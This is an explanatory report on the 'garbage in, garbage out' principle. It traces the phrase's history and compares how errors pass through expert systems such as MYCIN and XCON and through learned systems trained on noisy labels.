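# Garbage in, garbage out: how errors pass through expert systems and learned systems

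## What "garbage in, garbage out" claims, and the two kinds of system

"Garbage in, garbage out", or GIGO, is the principle that flawed input to a computer gives flawed output. Programmers were using the phrase by the 1950s, when input meant punched cards and hand-written instructions. People now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the input may be billions of words of text. In the 1970s and 1980s, much of the hope for AI rested on expert systems, programs that take facts and rules people have written down from a specialist's knowledge and apply them to a case. Most programs called AI today are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers, called parameters, to examples or rewards. Whether GIGO holds equally well for both kinds of system depends largely on how one interprets it.

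### Where the phrase came from

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In his 1864 memoir, Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, recalled that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" Babbage wrote that he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question. People quote this passage as the founding statement of GIGO, but it also describes an exception, at least for figures that somebody corrupts inside the machine. Babbage could design his Analytical Engine so that someone might stop it midway and turn its figure wheels to any digits, and the next calculation would still be correct. He thought this property useless, since the owner ought to keep the machine locked up.

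The earliest known use of the phrase in print is in *The Hammond Times* of Indiana on 10 November 1957. The article, which Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* transcribes, describes Army mathematicians and their computers, and it quotes a programmer named William Mellin: "If the problem has been sloppily programmed the answer will be just as incorrect." Mellin was blaming the programmer, not bad data. By October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase about the quality of the information that a Navy supply centre fed to its machine, so within four years it covered both faulty instructions and faulty data. This ambiguity did little harm while the two were easy to tell apart, but they are hard to separate in a learned system because the data largely take the place of instructions.

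Many books credit the phrase to George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traced the credit to a weak source, a comment Fuechsel left on a blog in 2004. He wrote that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959, while teaching customers to use the IBM 305 RAMAC computer, and had believed ever since that he coined it, but he asked, "Did I?" In 2007 an anonymous contributor added the claim to Wikipedia as fact. A book repeated it three years later, and in 2011 Wikipedia's editors cited the book as evidence. Fuechsel's own dates put him after Mellin, though he may well have come up with the phrase independently. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found a 1959 business journal that credits the phrase to an unnamed consultant, and World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* concludes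 that nobody knows who coined it.

Historians have taken more interest in the slogan's purpose. According to Sumner (2017), in *Garbage in, garbage out?*, industry sources promoted it to present the computer as a neutral tool that did exactly what people told it and nothing more. The industry had a motive. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports the work of Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history, on the American fear of "mechanical brains" in the 1950s. Computer makers responded to that fear with a public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress. If a machine returns only what people put into it, it is not their rival and is not to blame for the results. In July 1961 Vice-Admiral John Hayward told a reporter that a system "is only as good as the men who operate it", a remark that Zimmer (2005), in *GIGO (1961)*, found in the *Los Angeles Times*. That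 December W. E. Patton, a reader of the newspaper, complained that data processing people had coined "Gigo" "to defend their position", when a proper system ought to include controls that secure the right result.

It is hard to judge how deliberately the industry used the slogan. Sumner makes the point in one sentence of a seminar abstract, and Yood's material is about the campaign in general. Patton's letter does at least show that some people at the time heard the slogan as an excuse.

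### Building and running an expert system

The two kinds of system descend from an old division within AI. *Conjoined Twins*, an article by a historian of computing in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the field's early leaders, including Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, came to favour programs that manipulate symbols by logical steps over networks of simulated neurons. Expert systems belong to the symbolic side. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers cited work on neural networks far less than symbolic work.

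Suppose a bank wants to decide which loan applications to grant. To build an expert system, a programmer asks an experienced loan officer how she decides and writes her answers down as rules: if debt payments take more than 40% of income, refuse; if the applicant has held the same job for two years and never missed a payment, grant. These rules, together with general facts such as the current interest rate, make up the knowledge base. A separate program, usually called the inference engine, contains nothing about loans and applies whatever rules the knowledge base holds. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, had the same division. The programmer then runs the system on old applications and shows the officer where its results differ from hers, and she corrects the rules.

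To run the finished system, a clerk types in an applicant's details. The engine finds the rules whose conditions those details meet, adds their conclusions to the facts of the case, and searches again, until it reaches a decision or has no more rules to apply. It can also print the rules it used, so if the bank refuses an applicant, she can in principle get an explanation that a person can check line by line.

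### Training and running a learned system

To build a learned system for the same job, the bank starts from its records. Say it has 10,000 past loans, each with the applicant's details and a label, which is the answer attached to a training example. Here the label is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. One of the simplest learned systems turns the details into numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a parameter, and adds up the results:

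s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It then converts the sum into an estimated probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which always lies between 0 and 1.

Training finds good values for b and the w's, which start out arbitrary. The program computes p for a past loan, compares it with the label y, and changes each w by η(y − p)x, where η sets the size of the step. Suppose an applicant's debt payments came to half of income, so x = 0.5, and the program computes p = 0.8, but the applicant defaulted. With η = 0.1, the parameter for debt changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.04, so debt will count slightly more heavily against the next applicant. The program repeats this over all the records, many times, until its estimates stop improving on a batch of loans that the developers set aside. The developers then freeze the parameters. When a clerk enters a new application, the program computes p, and the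 bank grants the loan if p exceeds some cut-off. Nobody wrote a 40% rule, and although the parameters may have a similar effect, no line of the program states one.

A large language model (LLM) is a much bigger learned system, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses general text. No one needs to label this text, because the right answer is whatever comes next in it. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A bank might fine-tune on a few thousand application letters, each paired with an officer's decision. Some training uses rewards instead of fixed answers. People or another program score the model's outputs, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After training, the bank can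 ask the model its question in ordinary words, with the application attached.

### Where a fault can enter

A fault can get into either loan system at several points, and "input" is a loose enough word to cover all of them.

| Point of entry | Expert system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or program | The programmer types 4% where the officer said 40% | A bug makes the program read yearly income as monthly |
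| Training data | None; the nearest thing is a mistaken loan officer | The records show some defaulted loans as repaid |
| Reward or objective | None that the program pursues | The bank rewards loans granted and ignores defaults |
| Question put to the finished system | The clerk adds a zero to the applicant's income | The clerk adds a zero, or attaches a forged letter |

Faults that look equally small can have very different effects in the two kinds of system. The mistyped 4% affects every application, so the bank turns away nearly everyone with a car loan. By contrast, if one label wrongly shows the defaulter above as having repaid, the parameter for debt changes by +0.01 instead of −0.04. That is an error of 0.05 in one of many thousands of small steps, and correct records will mostly pull the parameter back. The mistyped 4% is easier to find, however, because a person who reads the rules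 has a fair chance of spotting it, while the wrong label is one of 10,000 that look alike.

### Two readings of the principle

GIGO can mean two things. The weak reading is that processing never adds information about the world that the inputs lack. The strong reading is that flawed input produces output that is flawed in a similar way and to a similar degree. Mellin's phrase "just as incorrect" expresses the strong reading.

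The weak reading has a mathematical form, the data processing inequality. Let W be the fact that the bank cares about, whether the applicant will repay. Let X be the material that the system works from, and Y the output that it computes from X alone. The mutual information I(X;W) measures how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about W. It equals H(W) − H(W|X), the uncertainty about W before and after seeing X. If half of all applicants repay, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit; a form that settled the matter would carry one bit of information about it, and a blank form would carry none. Then, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states the inequality,

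I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

The output cannot contain more information about repayment than the input it came from, whether the processing is fixed or partly random. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) includes a related theorem, with the comment "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

This theorem applies to every learned system, but it rules out less than it may seem to. X has to include everything the system draws on, so for a learned system it includes the training data as well as the application form. If an LLM correctly answers a question that contains a false statement, the correction may have come from pretraining, which would not violate the inequality. The inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. An encrypted file contains its whole message, but a reader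 with neither the key nor the computing time to break the encryption can't extract any of it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows formally that, for an observer with limited computing power, a fixed transformation can greatly increase the information the observer can extract.

The weak reading does not imply the strong one either. If eleven credit agencies each report whether an applicant has defaulted before, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a program that goes with the majority will be right about 92% of the time. Its output is more accurate than any of its inputs, and the inequality still holds, because the eleven reports together contain more information than one does. This improvement depends on the errors being random, so that they fall in no consistent direction and tend to cancel. If ten of the agencies had copied their reports from the eleventh, the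 majority would be right only 70% of the time. Systematic error goes in the same direction each time, so adding more reports that share it does not remove it.

Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026), in *From Garbage to Gold*, build a theory on much the same effect. They argue that GIGO, as a rule for preparing tables of data, dates from a time of small datasets and simple models. They started from a project at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi to predict first strokes and heart attacks, which used several thousand error-prone measurements on 588,105 patients with no manual cleaning. They report that it did significantly better than they would have expected of the standard risk model. To explain this, they separate two kinds of noise: errors in the recorded values, and what they call structural uncertainty, which would remain even if every value were correct because the chosen measurements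 only partly reveal the underlying condition. Cleaning removes the errors, but only adding further distinct measurements reduces structural uncertainty, so a table with many error-prone measurements can give better predictions than a clean table with few.

The proofs begin from an idealised case, with yes-or-no variables and independent errors, and the hospital result comes from one project that involved the theory's developers. Much of the old maxim also still holds. Clean data on many measurements would be better still, systematic error limits what breadth can achieve, and correcting the labels remains worthwhile. But the proofs and the hospital result do give good reason to doubt that the strong reading holds everywhere. It could also fail in the opposite direction, if a small fault produced a large one or a different kind of fault.

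### The claim under test

The cases that follow, from MYCIN to LLMs, mainly test the strong reading. They are also relevant to a broader claim, that modern AI is merely a larger expert system with the same failures. This claim has some appeal because both kinds of system run on material that people supplied and execute a program step by step. The idea that a computer can do only what people order it to do goes back to Ada Lovelace in the 1840s, and Alan Turing disputed it in 1950. *Conjoined Twins*, however, describes the move to neural networks trained on large datasets as a profound break with earlier AI. Systems built by different methods could still fail in similar ways, so their failures need to be compared separately.

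This report compares the two kinds of system by where the fault entered, whether the fault in the output resembled it in kind and size, whether the system gave any warning, and whether people could find and repair the fault.

The loan systems show why this distinction is useful. If the bank's records wrongly show every self-employed borrower at one branch as having defaulted, the learned system trained on them will probably give low estimates to self-employed applicants at other branches too. It may also give low estimates to salaried people with irregular incomes, who were not among the faulty records. The expert system with the mistyped 4% refuses exactly the people its mistyped rule covers. Neither system gives a warning, and the affected estimates and refusals look like any others. The programmer can repair the expert system by changing one number, but to repair the learned system, the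 bank has to work out which records were wrong, correct them and train again.

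## Hand-written rules: MYCIN and XCON

The imaginary loan system was easy to repair because one rule decided the case and the wrong number was plainly visible. Real expert systems spread a decision over hundreds or thousands of rules. A wrong number in one rule may make almost no difference, while adding a sound rule may make some previously correct answers wrong. MYCIN and XCON both show this. A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. XCON, first called R1, checked and completed customers' orders for computers from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

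### How MYCIN reached its advice

In a consultation with MYCIN, the physician answered a series of questions about the patient's age and sex, the suspected sites of infection and the laboratory results, and received a recommended course of antibiotics. The inference engine worked backwards from the goal of choosing a treatment. This required identifying the organisms present, so the engine looked up the rules that could identify an organism, then the facts those rules needed, and prompted the physician for any that were missing. The knowledge base held 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

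Edward Shortliffe described MYCIN in his doctoral thesis, and his *Details of the Consultation System* translates several of its rules into English. RULE037 has four conditions: nobody has yet identified the organism with certainty, and it is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and aerobic (it grows in oxygen). If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

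The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how strongly evidence supports or contradicts a conclusion. The builders had not planned to use such numbers. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, says they were added because the physicians who supplied the rules kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". A few of the factors came from published figures on disease, but most combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss. For example, the rule for burn patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that resists most common antibiotics and often kills. A certainty factor could therefore be a poor estimate of a probability and still do what its author wanted.

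To apply a rule, the program took the lowest certainty among its conditions and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, it combined them as

a + b(1 − a).

The second rule closes a fraction b of the gap between a and complete certainty. Suppose the physician is sure that the organism is an aerobic rod but only fairly sure of the stain, and enters gram-negative with a certainty of 0.7. RULE037 then supports its conclusion at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A second rule, based on where in the body the sample came from, supports the same family at 0.4. Together they give 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736.

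### A wrong number and a wrong fact

If the expert had written 0.6 in RULE037 instead of 0.8, the rule would contribute 0.42, and the second rule would raise this to 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.652. A factor 25% too low would thus make the final figure only 11% too low. The error would probably have no further effect, because 0.736 and 0.652 are both far above 0.2, the level past which MYCIN counted a conclusion as known. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a University of Texas course note, says that the program "plays it safe" by treating for every organism above that level.

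Suppose instead that the rules are correct but the laboratory misreads the stain as gram-positive, and the physician enters that result as certain. One condition of RULE037 is then false, so MYCIN ignores the rule. The family keeps the 0.4 from the second rule, unless that rule also requires a gram-negative stain, in which case the family has no support. Rules that require a gram-positive organism can now apply, and the list may fill with bacteria that the patient does not have. The wrong stain result therefore changes which rules apply, not just the weight of one rule as the wrong number did.

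Nothing on the screen would have revealed the mistake. For each fact, MYCIN stored the kind of answer to expect: yes or no, a number, an item from a fixed list, or anything at all. A fixed list is enough to reject a misspelt stain, but "gram-positive" is a valid answer even when it is wrong. The physician could ask for the reasoning, but would see rules applied correctly to the wrong stain, which helps only someone who already has a reason to doubt the stain.

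An answer could also mislead even if nobody had made a mistake. One question asked whether the dose of an earlier drug had been "adequate", and the rules used the reply as though the physician and the rule's writer meant the same thing by the word. Rule writers could attach a clarification to the question, but the builders admitted that it could still be misunderstood.

Because of the threshold, even small errors in the numbers could change a result. If a chain of three rules has factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 and starts from a certain fact, the conclusion comes out at 0.196 and counts as unknown. Changing 0.4 to 0.42 raises it to 0.206, which counts as known. The builders had added the threshold so that the program would not pursue very weak evidence and trouble the physician with questions about it.

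An early version of the arithmetic made the threshold more likely to cause errors. It subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the supporting total to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says that this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. The fault was in the formula, so it could happen even when every rule and fact was correct. Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula in about 1977 to divide the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals. The same evidence then gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995.

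### Testing the certainty factors

MYCIN's decisions were good enough, even before van Melle's change, that its builders began to ask how much the exact certainty factors mattered. In 1979 Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, and Greg Cooper tested this by running the program repeatedly on ten meningitis cases, each time rounding every certainty factor in the rules to a coarser scale. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, and the coarsest had two, so every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1. They compared the organisms and treatment from each run with those from the unaltered rules.

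| Cases out of ten | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different treatment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different organisms | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Same organisms | 1 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The treatment differed only in cases where the organisms also differed. With five steps or more, no patient's treatment changed. With two steps, factors are rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, so a factor of 0.2, one of the most common values in the rules, is reduced to 0. Even so, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment.

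Clancey attributed this stability partly to the structure of MYCIN's reasoning. Chains of rules were short, and conditions often held with complete certainty, so multiplying the certainty factors had little effect. For all but a few key questions, the conclusion usually came from a single rule rather than several, so the formula for combining them was seldom needed. The treatments were also stable because one drug works against many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms can still lead to the right prescription. Buchanan and Shortliffe accept that the certainty factors would look less reliable if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

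Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, disputed in 1976 the claim that the system was insensitive to its factors. Some of his rules had factors as low as 0.05, and he relied on several of them adding up to more than 0.2. Clancey himself had thought that changes mattered little above 0.2 and a great deal below it. The 1979 experiment is a fair test of that worry, since it used meningitis cases and a five-step scale rounds 0.05 to 0 and 0.15 to 0.2. Rounding the factors this way did not change the treatments.

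However, the experiment used only ten cases, and rounding is a mild kind of error. It raises some certainty factors and lowers others, much like random error. The experiment did not test systematic error, such as the bias introduced by an expert who consistently overrates the signs of one disease. Clancey and Cooper also left the conditions of the rules and the facts of the cases unchanged. Their result is evidence against the strong reading of GIGO for imprecise weights, but not for errors in the facts of a case, such as a misread stain.

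The ten cases came from a formal evaluation of MYCIN's meningitis advice, which the 1984 book also reports. The judges did not know which recommendations came from the program. *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) says that MYCIN, used as intended, did better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial diseases who were asked to work in the same way. That is a strong result for rules with such rough numbers in them, but this kind of comparison doesn't test whether the facts of each case are right. The builders had also meant to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, says they retired its knowledge base in 1978. So there is no record of how often wrong laboratory results or misunderstood questions would have spoiled its advice in daily use.

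### Brittleness

John McCarthy had argued since 1958 that computer programs needed common sense. In his 1984 lecture he called expert systems "brittle" because they lacked it. He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations.

His main example is a patient with cholera. If the physician tells MYCIN that the patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacterium, but the patient would most likely die long before that from severe diarrhoea, which also needs treatment. The physician's answers are all true, and the rule that matches the drug to the bacterium is probably sound, but the program lacks the rest of what a doctor knows about keeping a patient alive.

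McCarthy explains the gap by listing what MYCIN's rules could refer to, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death. Because the knowledge base could not express the danger of dying this week, no adjustment of certainty factors could have made the program put that danger ahead of clearing an infection. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, call MYCIN a shallow system for a similar reason. Its rules linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs without modelling how a disease causes its symptoms or how a treatment cures it.

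Medicine came to understand Legionnaires' disease and the *Legionella* bacterium that causes it only after MYCIN was finished. *Legionella* was therefore not on the program's fixed list of 120 organisms, and a physician who typed in the name got the message "unrecognized response". MYCIN was useless for this patient, but the physician at least learned that something was wrong. With cholera, the gap was in the rules rather than the vocabulary. MYCIN accepted the bacterium's name and gave its advice in the usual form, so the user got no warning.

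How much harm this could do is debatable. MYCIN was not intended for cholera, and McCarthy expected that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. The medical experts he consulted disagreed about selling the program to doctors. Some had no objection if somebody kept the knowledge base up to date with new tests, diseases and drugs. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this caution came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots, but he agreed that MYCIN did well only if its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations.

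The cholera case is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of GIGO. Under that reading, a flaw in the output should resemble a flaw in the input, but nobody entered anything false. The case is consistent with the weak reading, since a program can't supply knowledge that neither its rules nor its user put in.

### XCON and the cost of adding rules

The obvious way to fix a gap in a knowledge base is to write another rule. DEC did this with XCON for years, under commercial pressure, so XCON's record shows the drawbacks of this approach.

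DEC started the project in 1978 with a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes a program that took a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, worked out which parts to add or replace to complete the order, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's manufacturing organisation began using it regularly in January 1980. The job suited an expert system. Bobrow and colleagues report that three earlier attempts to automate it had failed, at least partly because the knowledge in conventional programs was hard to see or change.

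XCON's first prototype had roughly 750 rules. Bobrow and colleagues report that it grew to about 3,500 through more than 50 person-years of work, and they break down the additions by purpose. About half improved how the program did its original job, with somewhat less than 40% making major refinements to its knowledge and another 10% making minor ones to improve its output. The rest extended the job. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% widened the task itself, for instance to include the layout of cables.

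*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. Most of this was unavoidable, because a correct rule about which cabinet holds a certain disk drive could become wrong when DEC redesigned the cabinet. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year, and considers the effort to keep the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach.

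The customers saw little of this trouble. Soloway and colleagues call XCON's performance satisfactory, and *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture note, puts its accuracy at 95 to 98% over 80,000 orders by 1986. If that is right, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained a mistake. People usually had a good chance of noticing a mistake, because a missing part holds up a delivery, and DEC's customers paid only once their machines worked. A group at DEC sorted the reported problems by cause: a wrong description of a component, wrong configuration knowledge, incomplete knowledge, an error in the order, or a misunderstanding by the person who complained. Each kind of genuine fault had a named person responsible for correcting it. XCON itself gave no warning of most of these faults, but the organisation around it detected them. A hospital could not have tested MYCIN's advice so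 simply, because patients recover or die for many reasons.

### Why one rule disturbs another

Soloway and colleagues report that XCON became steadily harder to change as it grew. Ease of change had been part of the original appeal of rules, since MYCIN's builders had meant each rule to be a separate piece of knowledge that people could understand or modify without regard to the others.

Rules affect one another because they share the facts of the case. Suppose one rule in a program like XCON puts the next circuit board into any free slot, and another orders a second cabinet when boards remain and no slot is free. An engineer then adds a correct rule that reserves an extra slot beside a new disk controller to make room for its cable. A computer that used to fit into one cabinet no longer does, so the customer receives two. The fault appears in the cabinet order, though nobody has edited the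 cabinet rule. The earlier rules may have been correct for every machine DEC sold when they were written.

The order in which rules run causes further problems. Often the conditions of several rules are met at once, and the inference engine has to pick one. OPS5, the language of XCON's rules, let developers choose between two built-in strategies for this but not write their own. Such strategies generally favour rules that match recent facts or have more conditions. A new, more specific rule can therefore run before an old one and change the facts first. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, argue that this hidden choice makes the effect of a rule hard to predict. Another cause of XCON's difficulties, they write, was that its rules usually did not state their purpose. A maintainer could read every condition of a rule and still not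 know which part of the job depended on it.

MYCIN's builders had encountered the problem on a smaller scale. In 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the group, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the rest of Yu's set. Yu replied that his rules at least followed written guidelines, and that a newcomer's addition to the older rules on blood infections would probably make the system malfunction. He wrote that adding a rule was easy, but that the difficulty came "when the system starts giving incorrect therapy".

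Clancey worked out the reason with a toy system for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. He believed each of its three rules was valid. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, many clouds support it at 0.1, and summer counts against it at −0.9. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula of the time gives 0.19 − 0.9 = −0.71, so the system advises against carrying an umbrella. Clancey himself put the value at +0.5. Clouds and a forecast of rain are weak evidence in winter, when both are common, but much stronger evidence in summer, when he expected neither. The three rules cannot express this, because each gives its evidence the same weight in all conditions. He concluded that he had long assumed rules were independent merely because they looked like separate objects.

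### Checking a set of rules

Some of these faults can be found before anyone runs a case. Shortliffe's thesis called for checking every new rule against the existing ones for problems including contradiction and subsumption. Two rules contradict each other if they draw opposite conclusions from the same conditions. One rule subsumes another if it draws the same conclusion from only some of the other's conditions. Whenever the narrower rule applies, the broader one does too, and the program counts the shared evidence twice.

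In the worked example, a rule that gave 0.4 to any gram-negative rod would subsume RULE037. Because the physician entered the stain at 0.7, this rule would contribute 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, raising the total from 0.56 to 0.56 + 0.28 × 0.44 = 0.683 without any new evidence. The combining formula climbs quickly towards 1, so repetition can turn weak evidence into strong. Ten rules at 0.1, for example, give a total of 0.65, which is reasonable if they are based on ten independent signs but badly wrong if they are all based on the same one. Shortliffe therefore insisted that rule writers put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule.

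To look for gaps, a developer lists the combinations of conditions that could occur and checks that some rule covers each. Two possible stains, two shapes and two reactions to oxygen make eight combinations, which a person can go through with an expert in a few minutes, but 20 yes-or-no conditions make more than a million. Yu had split his evidence into many small rules partly because he doubted that anyone could write a larger rule for every combination without missing some. Clancey answered that the group could check the coverage for him. He worried more about combinations that no expert had ever considered, where the formula would produce a number anyway. He advised asking the expert what he would think if both pieces of evidence turned up together, and writing a new rule if the answer differed from the computed one.

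A set of rules could fail a consistency check and still work well in practice. If several diagnoses exclude one another, the certainty factors that a single observation gives them should not add up to more than 1. Shortliffe noted in an internal memo that MYCIN's rules often broke this requirement, but the program still gave good advice. Rules that passed the checks could also give bad advice, because such checks only compare rules with one another, and only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the rules are correct. The tetracycline rule contradicts no other rule, and a complete table of bacteria and drugs would have no empty cell for the dying cholera patient, because it has no column for diarrhoea.

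DEC eventually decided that checking and patching would not be enough for XCON, and developed a new rule language, RIME, to make the rules easier to maintain. By 1987 its programmers were writing XCON's successor in RIME, although XCON was still configuring computers satisfactorily.

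## Wrong labels and junk text: random errors in training data

When a rule in MYCIN or XCON was wrong, there was usually no other rule to counteract it. In a learned system, many training examples bear on the same point, so the correct ones can outweigh the wrong ones. Whether they do depends less on how many examples are wrong than on whether they are wrong in the same way.

### Why random errors cancel

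Suppose a program is being trained to recognise handwritten digits, but the people labelling the images are careless. They mislabel 80% of the images, each time picking one of the nine wrong digits at random. Of 1,000 images of a 3, about 200 are labelled 3, and about 89 are given each of the nine wrong labels. The correct label is still by far the most common.

Because of this lead, a program trained on these labels can still answer correctly. It computes a probability for each digit, and the values that best fit the labels are 0.2 for 3 and 0.089 for each of the others. If it answers with the most probable digit, it answers 3 every time. The low probability is also a possible sign of wrong labels, since a program trained on correct labels would put it close to 1.

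In general, let there be K classes and an error rate e, spread evenly over the wrong classes. Each wrong label then has a share of e/(K − 1), and the true label leads as long as

1 − e > e/(K − 1), which is the same as e < (K − 1)/K.

The limit on the share of wrong labels is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. Exactly at the limit, every label is equally common whatever the image shows. Peng and Jin (2025) point out in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* that the labels then carry no information about the true class. By the data processing inequality, no training method can recover any from them. Beyond the limit, the labels become informative again. For example, if two-class labels were always wrong, swapping them would make them all correct.

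The true label leads reliably only if there are enough examples. Ten images of a 3 would be expected to have two correct labels and about one of each wrong digit, so a wrong digit will often tie with the right one or beat it. With 1,000 images, the expected lead is about 110 labels, several times the variation due to chance.

The bank's loan records give a way to work out the price of random error when there are two classes. Suppose a fraction e of the records, chosen at random, show the opposite of what happened. Applicants who really repay with probability q will appear to repay with probability

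q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q.

With e = 0.4, good applicants who repay 90% of the time appear to repay 58% of the time, and bad ones who repay 10% of the time appear to repay 42% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16, a fifth of its true size. Chance variation in an average falls in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so the bank needs 5² = 25 times as many records to see the smaller gap equally clearly. In general, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) credits this result to Angluin and Laird (1988). If 10% of the records are wrong, the bank needs about 1.6 times as many examples; at 45% it needs 100 times as many, and at 50% no number is enough.

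Even with plenty of records, the errors distort the predicted probabilities of repayment, though they leave the order of the applicants unchanged. A bank that lends to anyone above 0.5 will make the same decisions as before, but one that requires 0.8 will refuse everybody, because even an applicant who is certain to repay is now given a probability of 0.6.

Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones, even when far fewer labels are wrong. Suppose the labellers are careful with every digit except 3, and label 60% of the 3s as 8, whatever the 3 looks like. If all ten digits are equally common, only 6% of the labels are wrong, compared with 80% in the earlier example. But the most common label for a 3 is now 8, so a program that fits the labels will call every 3 an 8. More data only makes it more certain that the program will learn the wrong answer, because 60% of the 3s are still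 labelled 8 whether there are a thousand images or a million.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. If the same people label the test images, the faulty program will agree with 96% of their labels, while a program that recognised every digit correctly would agree with only 94%.

### Mislabelled images and memorised labels

Experiments on neural networks, the learned systems behind most image recognition, support much of this arithmetic. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using up to 100 for every correctly labelled image. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest ratio, an average of 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each wrong digit received 10. Their best network still recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set.

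Networks tolerated fewer random labels when the pictures were harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, a network had the right class among its top five guesses more than 70% of the time. The type of network also mattered. With 100 random labels per correct one, the simplest network tested recognised only 40% of the MNIST digits.

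The likely mechanism is the one in the loan example, where each record moves the parameters a little. Developers usually average these movements over a batch of examples, here 128, before updating the parameters. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that within a batch the movements from random labels "roughly cancel out", while those from correct labels add up. They also found that larger batches made the networks more tolerant of errors, which supports this explanation.

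Their figures also fit the estimate above of how many more labels are needed to offset random errors. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23 times as many. The share of labels known to be correct fell from 1/11 to 1/51, a factor of about 4.6, whose square is about 21.5. The two-class formula does not strictly apply to ten digits, but the same reasoning about a weak signal gives nearly the right answer.

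They then made the errors less random by skewing the bad labels towards particular wrong digits, with 20 bad labels for each good one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. They didn't test cases where a wrong label was more common than the right one, as with the 3s labelled 8. They also didn't test errors that depend on the individual image, such as those of a labeller who misreads only faint handwriting. For a given number of examples, training on correct labels always gave better accuracy.

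Half a year earlier, another experiment had seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned to reproduce all of the random labels, but scored 9.8% on new images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also scored 100% in training, but between 86% and 89% on new images. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes.

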